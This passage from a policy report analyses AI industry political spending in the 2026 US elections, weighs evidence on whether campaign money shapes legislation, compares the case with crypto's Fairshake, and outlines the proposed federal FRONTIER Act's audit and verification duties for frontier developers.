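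The June order is not a binding frontier rule, because a developer can decline the review without penalty. It also gives the government little help in court against SB 53, because the two don't conflict. A company can submit a model for federal review and still publish the documents California requires.

### What connects these steps to the industry

The December order gave the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto a role in each of Sections 3 through 8. Officials were to consult the advisor on which state laws to challenge and which to list, and the advisor was to help write the legislative recommendation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held that post when Trump signed the order. He has backed the nonprofit Innovation Council Action. This is firm evidence that a technology investor had a formal role in the policy, but it doesn't show that a donor to Leading the Future did.

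The evidence about the June order is weaker. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) writes that Trump reportedly postponed the May signing after calls from technology leaders, including Sacks, who was by then a former official. If so, industry figures helped delay even a voluntary scheme. Mitchell does not establish what they asked for or which changes they obtained.

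xAI benefited most visibly, since the Justice Department supported it in two lawsuits. Its owner, Musk, was one of the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign. The department could also have chosen those cases because they fitted the administration's existing views on diversity policy and state regulation.

The claim that Leading the Future's donors bought the December order is an inference, because no public evidence connects a particular contribution to a provision of the order or to a decision to sue a state. The order repeats the industry's argument against a patchwork of state laws, but many Republicans, including Trump, already favoured a single national standard.

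## What did the AI super PACs win in the 2026 elections?

Leading the Future supported many winners in the 2026 congressional elections, but a lot of them were already favourites. In the general election it spent the most, about $5 million, on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Public First's candidates won almost all their primaries, but it spent more than half of its money on Alex Bores, who lost. The national swing to the Democrats explains most of the November defeats better than AI does.

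### Counting candidates

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost, and the other two were presumably still waiting for a result.

The network's winning run began in March, when its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three won. But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that Gober and Steinmann, both endorsed by Trump, each took more than half the vote. Texas holds a run-off when nobody does, so neither race was close. In Georgia, the network spent $1.1 million on Republicans Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, who won nominations for safe seats. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) notes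 that the network had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones.

Counting candidates gives a small gift to a certain winner the same weight as millions spent in a close race. By White's count in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), 61 percent of the contests that AI and crypto super PACs entered were safe bets, but these received only 18 percent of the money. She considers a general-election race competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rates it a toss-up or as leaning to one party, and a primary competitive if the polls are close. She thinks the groups enter safe races to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates.

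The July count also includes nominations as victories. Buckhout won her nomination but lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The count omits the network's largest expense, the $8.2 million it spent against Bores, because the network supported no candidate in that race.

Leading the Future can reasonably defend its spending in safe seats. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and the winner may stay for decades. Fox News reported that the network had pledged $1.5 million to Kingston, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, all of whom had primary challengers in reliably Republican seats. Money could have decided any of those primaries, so it wasn't necessarily wasted on seats rated "safe" in the general election. But the network can't claim much credit where its candidate was already well ahead.

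### Counting money

Leading the Future spent about $27 million of its $37.3 million in independent expenditures on primaries and $10 million on the general election. The general election figure is a WIRED estimate reported by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Other records support the split. Sledge found that the two AI networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Citation Needed put Public First's spending at $23.3 million in October, nearly all of it on primaries. Subtracting Public First's spending from the combined total leaves $27.4 million for Leading the Future.

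The next table covers four of the network's most expensive races, all of them seriously contested. The amounts come from Citation Needed.

| Contest | Leading the Future's spending | Its aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.2 million | Defeat Alex Bores | Achieved |
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million | Elect Darline Graham | Failed in the general election |
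| Illinois 2nd district, Democratic primary | $1.4 million | Nominate Jesse Jackson Jr. | Failed |
| Illinois 8th district, Democratic primary | $1.1 million | Nominate Melissa Bean | Achieved |

The network got the result it wanted for $9.3 million of this $15.9 million, or 58 percent. That is far below its success rate when counted by candidate, and nearly all of the $9.3 million was spent in New York. Without the Bores race, the share falls to 14 percent, because only $1.1 million of the remaining $7.7 million went to a winner, Bean. How well the network did in contested races therefore depends mostly on how much credit it deserves for Bores's defeat.

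These percentages are approximate because some of the other $21.4 million, which was spread over 46 races at an average of about $465,000, also went to close races. For example, American Mission spent $590,428 on Flint. Fox News had described his Montana seat as reliably Republican, but *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the race was still too close to call the morning after the election.

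White's main finding in the same article is that the side backed by AI and crypto money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by that morning. This is a poor measure of the AI groups alone, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million she counts on the losing side was crypto money spent in one race, the Ohio Senate election.

### Darline Graham and the data centres

Graham, a sitting senator seeking a full term, won the Republican nomination in a run-off. Leading the Future supported her in both the run-off and the general election, which she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat and a doctor.

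Published totals for the network's support grew as late reports came in. In late September, the Andrews campaign's website *Data Center Darline* (2026) put the total at more than $1.1 million. White counted nearly $4.1 million the day after the election, Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and the tracker's total reached $5.2 million by the end of November. Almost half of that $5.2 million came from the pro-data-centre committee Building the Future.

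South Carolina was a bad place to make that argument in 2026. *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026) reported that 13 of the state's counties had imposed moratoriums on data centres since January, six of them in September. Andrews had given her opponent, Graham, a nickname about data centres. On her website, Andrews quoted Graham saying "I just said I'm for data centers", blamed her for tax breaks that would raise families' electricity and water bills, and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the people paying to elect Graham.

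Building the Future began advertising about two weeks after that website appeared. Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026), quoting a New York Times report, described the race in late October as "unexpectedly tight" and the advertising as the data centre industry's first spending on elections. Graham was therefore probably in trouble before most of the committee's money arrived. The money may have helped her, or it may have confirmed what Andrews was telling voters about who paid for Graham's campaign, and the result fits either account. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported that the candidates' positions on data centres mattered personally to some voters, but it can't show how many votes they changed.

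### Why so little money went to contested seats

The Graham race was an exception. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then the networks had spent nearly $60 million, so about $3 million had gone to those races, a small fraction of what went into the New York primary.

Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis. The total then rose to about $10 million, still mostly in safe seats, and Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Late spending also raised the 5 percent figure to 9 percent. By the end of November, the contests over Graham's seat in South Carolina and Gabe Evans's House seat in Colorado had together received about $5.8 million of the two networks' $63.7 million,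 including what Leading the Future spent on Graham's run-off.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in politics, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is plausible, but a network that wants allies in both parties has another reason to stay out of contested general elections. These races help decide which party controls Congress, so spending in them risks antagonising the party it is meant to defeat, while supporting a safe incumbent does not carry that risk.

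The retreat was also less complete than the 5 percent figure might suggest. AI committees of all kinds had spent $55.5 million in federal races by mid-August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and $79 million by election day, so 30 percent came in the last eleven weeks. By August, at least another $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races, which the win rates for Congress don't include.

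### Public First by the same measures

Public First did even better in CNBC's July count, having won every race it had entered except Bores's. Measured by money, though, it did worse than Leading the Future. The spending on Bores listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* is 57 percent of everything Public First's two party arms spent, while Leading the Future spent 18 percent of its total on losing races, counting Graham and Jackson.

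By that measure Public First did worse than its rival, but it had also chosen harder races. Its three candidates in the Texas primaries, the Republicans Alexandra Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, all went to run-offs, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary after the network spent $1.62 million on her. Transformer wrote in March that Public First was giving up easy wins it could boast about to spend where its money might make a difference. A group that does this should expect to lose more often, so its losses are weaker evidence of poor judgement.

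It is harder to tell what Public First's wins did for its cause. Transformer found that Allred and Mealer had said little publicly about AI. A representative of the network said both had expressed "strong views" on it privately, but outsiders can't check that claim.

In the general election, the network spent about $600,000 against Evans, a Republican incumbent, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. In Alabama's second district, the network's Republican arm had spent $959,908 to help Rhett Marques win the nomination, but he lost to Representative Shomari Figures even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. Pete Ricketts, whom the network had supported in his primary with a much smaller sum, kept his Senate seat in Nebraska.

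### How each side described the outcome

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Graham's defeat gives this claim some support, but it is otherwise too strong, because Leading the Future had put little money into contested seats and most of the candidates it supported in safe seats probably won. Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including Republicans backed by Public First.

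Leading the Future described its record as a series of wins. It claimed victory after the March primaries, when its candidates' leads made that easy, and presented its later spending in Republican primaries as the next step. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, observes that readers would not learn from the crypto and AI industries' own statements that most of their money in competitive races supported candidates who lost.

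Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was much less positive, saying in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated the remark as an admission of failure. Altman spoke a month before the general election, so he can't have been judging its results. The spending was working by the usual measures at that point, since Bores had lost and nearly all of Leading the Future's candidates had won their nominations. Altman made the remark within days of the news that Greg Brockman did not plan to repeat his gift to the network. Both men may have been thinking of the damage to OpenAI's reputation and the anger of its staff, which a win rate doesn't measure.

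### Why the November candidates lost

The swing toward Democrats best explains most of the defeats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias 2026) reports that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas on the same night that Andrews won in South Carolina. A donor who used October polls to choose a Republican in a close race was likely to see that candidate lose, whatever the donor thought about AI.

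White's list of races allows a rough check. AI groups put about $7.3 million behind Republicans who lost competitive Senate races. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million of that on Graham, and about $2.1 million, most of it from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, went to races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. AI groups also spent about $1.2 million against Republicans who lost close House races. Public First opposed Evans, and Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout. Democrats won all of these races, and groups that want strict rules did better here mainly because they were opposing Republicans. When Public First supported a Republican in Alabama, he lost too.

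Other wealthy donors also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists the defeats of Elon Musk's choice in Texas and of the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who were themselves candidates. Crypto's committees also lost heavily, though crypto's data centres were not an issue for voters in Ohio.

AI money helped both parties, not just the one that lost. White counts $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans across the whole election. But the Democratic figure includes spending on both sides of the Bores primary, because money attacking one Democrat benefited another. Without the two networks' spending in that primary, the totals for the two parties are almost exactly equal.

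Anger over data centres is the strongest rival explanation. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Javaid (2026), in *Voters are fed up with data centers*, found that both parties had spent millions of dollars on advertisements attacking them, which campaigns were unlikely to do if their polling showed that the issue didn't sway voters. The issue was also prominent in the one contested race where Leading the Future spent heavily.

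However, the ballot measures are weaker evidence about Congress than the score of 40 to 1 suggests. They concerned data centres in particular places, where people expected to live with the noise and the bills, and a resident can vote against a local project and still vote for the Republican Senate candidate. Both parties also attacked data centres, which limits how much the issue can explain a national swing towards one of them. Axios judged in July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone. A better test would compare Graham's vote with that of other Republicans on the South Carolina ballot who had said less about data centres. The issue probably hurt her if she ran well behind them, but the party swing would be enough to explain her defeat if she ran level with them.

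Some of the candidates may also have been weak. Graham had not won her nomination outright, which suggests that many Republicans had doubts about her before Andrews mentioned data centres. This could explain why a normally Republican state was competitive, but it doesn't explain much about the other races. Susan Collins, for example, had held her seat for decades before she lost in Maine with $810,000 of support from Alliance for a Better Future.

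The results are also harder to interpret because much of the advertising had little to do with AI. In the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026), the AI and crypto groups' television spots and fliers only occasionally alluded to their industries and focused instead on fighting President Trump and supporting liberal policies. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in the state had received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs, whose generic names hid the connection. Public First used such names too. Advertising of this kind might still win votes, but its success or failure doesn't show whether voters liked the sponsor's position on AI.

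One advertisement did make the argument directly. Alliance for a Better Future's ad supporting Senator Roger Marshall in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, far too little to test the message in a statewide election.

### What voters were not asked

Before the midterms, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described them as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. The elections tested whether people wanted data centres nearby, but not whether they wanted frontier developers to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors or report dangerous incidents, since none of the main contests was decided by those duties.

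In New York's 12th district, both leading candidates had sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared about frontier safety could have chosen either. In South Carolina, the argument was about electricity, water, tax breaks and the influence of Silicon Valley. Someone who voted for Andrews because of a proposed data centre in Spartanburg may have no opinion on audits of frontier models. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may still welcome a data centre that brings jobs.

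The two concerns do overlap in politics. When he spoke to Sledge, Claypool listed data centres alongside AI systems whose makers say they will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". General distrust of AI companies could make a vote for safety rules easier to defend. It could also lead a new member of Congress to focus instead on electricity prices, which more voters mentioned and which a frontier safety law would not lower.

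## Can political spending shape AI law even when its candidates lose?

It can, because donors can influence a law without replacing the people who vote on it. They can use money to get into meetings where officials settle a bill's wording, to bring a neglected subject before Congress, and to frighten legislators they never attack. Researchers have good experimental evidence on whether money gets donors access, but very little on whether it frightens legislators. The closest precedent is Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. Congress passed one of the industry's two main bills after the 2024 election, but about half of Fairshake's 2026 spending went to the losing side.

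### Changing who is elected

If AI money changed the membership of Congress, candidates who received it would do better than similar candidates who didn't, and the winners would vote differently on AI from the opponents they beat. A network's win rate can't show whether either is true, because the network chooses which candidates to support.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 40 earlier field experiments and ran nine new studies. In most of these, a real campaign randomly chose which voters would get its mail, calls, visits or advertisements, and researchers compared how those voters and the others voted. The table shows the average effects in the earlier studies.

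| Contest and timing | Average effect on the vote (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

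Their best guess is that a campaign close to a general election changes the vote of about one person in 800. They think this is because most voters know by autumn which candidate belongs to their party, and little in a leaflet will outweigh that. Rival advertising can't be cancelling out the campaign's, because the opponent doesn't know which voters the campaign left alone. They did find that voters can be persuaded against a candidate with unusually unpopular positions when the other side works hard to identify those who might switch. That would fit the attacks on Darline Graham over data centres better than the advertising that AI donors bought for her.

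Primary voters can't choose by party label, so a campaign has more room to persuade them. Kalla and Broockman call the effect in primaries clear, but their interval includes zero, and the average comes from only seven estimates. The two most precise were 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 for mail. The largest estimates came from small studies of phone calls and door-to-door visits. None of the studies tested television, where much of the money spent against Alex Bores went. The research supports the view that advertising works better in primaries, but it doesn't show how much better.

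The best evidence on television advertising comes from *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which studied general elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets that saw different numbers of advertisements. Each airing had two to four times as much effect in races for Congress and governor as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for offices such as attorney general. Voters know less about those candidates, so they learn more from an advertisement. The same reasoning should apply to a primary between little-known candidates, like the one Bores lost. Attorney general races are also an obvious place for AI donors to spend, because advertising has more effect there and attorneys general enforce the frontier laws in California and Illinois.

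Even a decisive advertisement changes policy only if the candidates disagree. Bores lost to a co-sponsor of his own act.

### Access and the wording of bills

If money bought access, donors would get meetings that similar non-donors didn't. If it also bought influence over drafting, lawmakers would include donors' requests in bills more often than equally good requests from others.

Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested the first of these directly in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted House members to co-sponsor a ban on a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. A random third of the offices received an email that called these members donors, while the rest received the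 same email with "constituents" in place of "donors".

Kalla and Broockman report that the member of Congress or chief of staff met with 12.5 percent of the groups described as donors (about eight of 64 offices) and 2.4 percent of the others (about three of 127). The groups described as donors were no more likely to get a meeting of any kind, but they met more senior people. The email didn't even claim that they had given to that particular member. A super PAC donor who has spent millions presumably gets at least as much attention.

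The experiment doesn't show that meetings change laws. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, with the same rate in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. Large AI companies also have access to lawmakers without donating. OpenAI's chief executive testified to the Senate two years before Leading the Future existed, so a donation may add less access for OpenAI than it did for CREDO's members.

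Studies of votes find weaker evidence that money matters. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, surveyed nearly 40 papers on campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four estimates, money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. In their own simplest analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's score on business issues by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared once they allowed for each member's usual voting record.

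In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies don't give far more if contributions buy policies worth billions. Defence contractors and their staff gave about $13 million in 2000, when the government bought roughly $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. Ansolabehere and colleagues, who were trying to answer Tullock's question, concluded that most people donate for much the same reasons they give to charity, and that an individual contribution buys little.

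That conclusion may not apply to super PACs. When the paper was written, a company's political committee could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle. All such committees spent about $20 million on independent expenditures in 2000, less than a third of what crypto groups spent on one Ohio Senate race in 2026. The donors also differ, since 21 million people made small donations in 2000, while four people have supplied almost all of Leading the Future's reported money.

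Studies of votes also miss changes that legislators make to a bill before voting on it, such as the removal of the audit requirement from SB 53. Lobbying explains that change at least as well as election money does, since Leading the Future had not spent anything on a candidate at that point.

### Setting the agenda

If political spending set the agenda, Congress would take up the donors' subject sooner, and candidates in both parties would adopt the donors' position before anyone had bought an advertisement. The donors could then benefit even if their candidate lost, because the winner would also have adopted their position.

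In two races where the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent millions, the industry could expect some sympathy from whoever won. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin", but he had changed his position by the time he ran for the Senate in 2024. White (2026) suggests in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* that he may have hoped for crypto money. Fairshake instead spent more than $10 million on his Democratic opponent, Elissa Slotkin, who won. In Nebraska in 2026, it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who, White notes, had also spoken positively about crypto.

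There is less evidence of this for AI. House Republicans proposed the moratorium on state AI laws three months before Leading the Future launched, so the network didn't put preemption on the agenda, though it may have helped to keep it there. Its advertisements seldom mention AI, so they are very unlikely to have persuaded voters to want a national framework. Any influence the network has had on the agenda has probably come through candidates who seek its support and learn which phrases to use.

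### Fairshake in 2024 and 2026

The crypto industry spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. White credits the money with helping to elect at least six senators and more than a dozen House members. That probably overstates its effect. According to White, 82 percent of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

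Ohio offers the strongest evidence that political spending changed who held office. Crypto committees spent about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Moreno then voted for the industry's stablecoin bill and helped write a draft of its larger bill on crypto markets. But Trump also carried Ohio that year, and Moreno might have won without the money.

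In 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which promotes the use of stablecoins, crypto tokens backed by dollars. The larger Clarity Act would write lighter rules for most of the crypto market into federal law. The House passed a version in 2025, but Senate Democrats stopped it from advancing in September 2026. In mid-November, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) still treated its passage before January as an open question.

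After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side.

Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections, which implies that it won nine of 14 competitive primaries. Crypto super PACs together spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, including $30.8 million supporting the winning side. Kalla and Broockman's work would predict this pattern, but the swing to the Democrats could also have produced it, since all three of Fairshake's losing candidates in November were Republicans. The network was vulnerable to such a swing because it spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats (Grigera Naón 2026, *Crypto PACs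 spent $170 million on the midterms*).

### The money or the president?

Crypto companies got much of what they wanted without Congress. White counts at least 21 enforcement cases or investigations that federal agencies dropped or paused after Trump returned to office. His appointees also reinterpreted the agencies' powers in the industry's favour. The industry therefore owes these gains more to him than to any House member Fairshake helped elect.

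The two explanations overlap because the industry also spent money on the president. Crypto and AI companies and their executives have given hundreds of millions of dollars to Trump's campaigns since 2024, by White's account, and many of the same companies have enriched him personally through his crypto ventures. That differs from Fairshake's spending in congressional races, so a super PAC that copies only Fairshake shouldn't expect the same results.

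The stablecoin law is better evidence that election spending can shape legislation. The bill needed Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the president's support alone could not have supplied them. Fairshake had spent years supporting friendly members of both parties.

The crypto industry wanted the Clarity Act because a later administration can reverse whatever friendly regulators have done, but the president's own friendliness to the industry became an obstacle to the bill. Trump reported more than $1.4 billion of income from his crypto ventures in 2025, and Democrats demanded limits on such profits as a condition of their support. Republicans offered a rule that would expire when he left office and capped fines at $500,000, according to White in *Issue 107*. The bill needed at least seven Democratic votes to pass, and seven of the Democratic senators most open to crypto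 legislation said the draft fell short, citing concerns that also included consumer protection and illicit finance.

Crypto is an imperfect guide to AI because its main burden was federal enforcement, which a president's appointees can stop. Frontier developers' main duties come from state laws, which a president cannot cancel or decline to enforce. AI donors therefore need Congress, state legislatures or the courts more than crypto donors did.

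### Where AI differs from crypto

Voters pay more attention to AI than to crypto. White cites a CoinDesk survey in which only 17 percent of voters knew that Trump had co-founded a crypto company, while data centres had become an issue in campaigns across the country by autumn 2026. Legislators are less free to please donors when voters are watching. Frontier safety is a partial exception. Few voters have heard of SB 53 or would notice if a committee removed its audit clause, so on this question AI is more like crypto than one would expect from the arguments about electricity bills.

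Leading the Future also has a well-funded opponent in Public First, so a legislator who angers Leading the Future can at least hope for help. Fairshake faced no comparable network of crypto sceptics.

Finally, AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have supported different laws, so a legislator can cite one leading developer against another. Crypto donors were also divided in 2026, but over which party to support. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who had given Fairshake $5 million in 2024, instead put more than $21 million into a committee for candidates loyal to Trump. The disagreement over AI regulation also extends to crypto donors. Ripple gave Fairshake $48 million, while Ripple's Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which favours AI regulation and spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win his Colorado primary.

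The industry's division may not help supporters of the strictest rules. Companies would be more united against a proposal that every developer opposed, such as SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, than they were against Illinois's audits.

### The case that the spending backfired

Crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Senate primary, $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House primary there, and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three won in November, so Congress now has three new members with a personal reason to distrust the crypto industry. Stratton and Ford had told voters about the spending, and White thinks it became a liability once people knew its source.

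Sherrod Brown won another Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him. The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called his return a major setback and said his priorities might shape the Democrats' crypto policy, according to EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026). Lang and Price (2026) add in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressives had successfully attacked their primary opponents' ties to crypto.

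The argument that AI industry spending backfires rests mainly on Bores, whom the attacks made nationally known, and on Annie Andrews, who made her opponent's donors a campaign issue. Greg Brockman's donations also caused trouble inside OpenAI, where staff objected to them.

People remember the candidates who attacked the industry and won, but others lost. Stella Pekarsky, a Democrat in a 2025 special election in Virginia, told supporters that she had taken no money from crypto committees, then lost the primary to James Walkinshaw, who had $1 million of crypto support. A proper test of whether anger at the donors changes votes would involve revealing an advertisement's funders to a random half of voters and comparing their choices with everyone else's. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of that anger from the strength of the candidates or, in November, from the national swing.

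Even if the spending provoked a backlash among voters, it doesn't seem to have led legislators to write stricter frontier bills. Illinois's audit requirement is the only major tightening since Leading the Future launched, and it doesn't look like retaliation because OpenAI supported it.

### Why deterrence is hard to see

When a donor's threat to spend money works, the donor spends nothing, and the threat does not appear in campaign finance filings. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who study only the money donors spend to police who count a gun in a robbery only if someone fires it.

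Deterrence should still leave indirect signs. Strict bills would attract fewer sponsors or start out weaker, and legislators would soften their positions as their own primaries approached. These changes would be greatest after a well-publicised defeat. Crypto's leaders have openly encouraged politicians to fear opposing the industry. After Brown lost in 2024, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Lang and Price report that, the day after the 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman told members of Congress that they could protect consumers and jobs or "fight progress".

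The Senate's vote on the Clarity Act is the best evidence against him. Democrats blocked the bill weeks before an election, while Fairshake still had plenty of money. Crypto committees had raised about $260 million for the midterms and had roughly $90 million of it left. They could afford to carry out their threat, but it still failed, at least on a bill that also involved the president's own profits. Senators are harder to frighten than House members, though, because only about a third of them face voters in each election.

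The evidence from AI law is ambiguous. No state has revived SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, as we would expect if political spending had deterred legislators, but Newsom's veto explains this equally well. The network's threat against Bores also didn't stop Illinois from going further than New York.

There are still good reasons to take deterrence seriously. Few voters ask their representatives for a frontier safety law, so a legislator gains little by sponsoring one, and even a small risk of a well-funded attack could outweigh the benefit. Even candidates who survive an attack have to raise more money and spend months answering the advertisements.

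White argues that crypto's losses have greatly reduced the fear that its influence depends on. That is probably true for members in competitive general elections, where the industry did worst. But legislators in safe seats worry more about primaries, and crypto's committees won most of their competitive primaries. Leading the Future has about $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, or about 280 at $71,000 each, the average Meta spent per Illinois race. State legislators cannot know in advance which of them it will target.

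## What federal frontier rules are proposed, and what must happen for one to pass?

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require audits of the largest AI developers and let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model. It would also displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to pass the bill they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

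### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Its main safety duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the same test California uses. These companies would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years.

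That phrase covered much more than frontier safety. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law on watermarking AI content. The document also said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It kept the earlier bill's frontier rules and dropped most of the rest. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy guessed that the discarded sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research had been there to attract votes. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only days before the bill's introduction. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who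 co-sponsored the bill, gave the hack as a reason to pass it, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office.

The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that.

### Three tiers of duties

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but sorts developers by both revenue and spending. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both tests, a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells almost nothing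 would escape most of the duties.

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to Parshall. The July definition of an incident is also broader than California's because it includes any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

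Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had done so. These rules resemble the Illinois law, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

Each very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response.

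Verifiers would apply a permissive standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A company that expects its model to cure diseases or add trillions of dollars to the economy could therefore justify a considerable risk of mass deaths. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which involves some weighing of benefits but also depends on other factors.

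The July bill also gives nobody the power to make a developer adopt a verifier's corrections in ordinary circumstances. The developer must respond to the verifier's report, and can be fined for failing to respond or for misleading the government. The most the verifier can do is refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The power to stop a model

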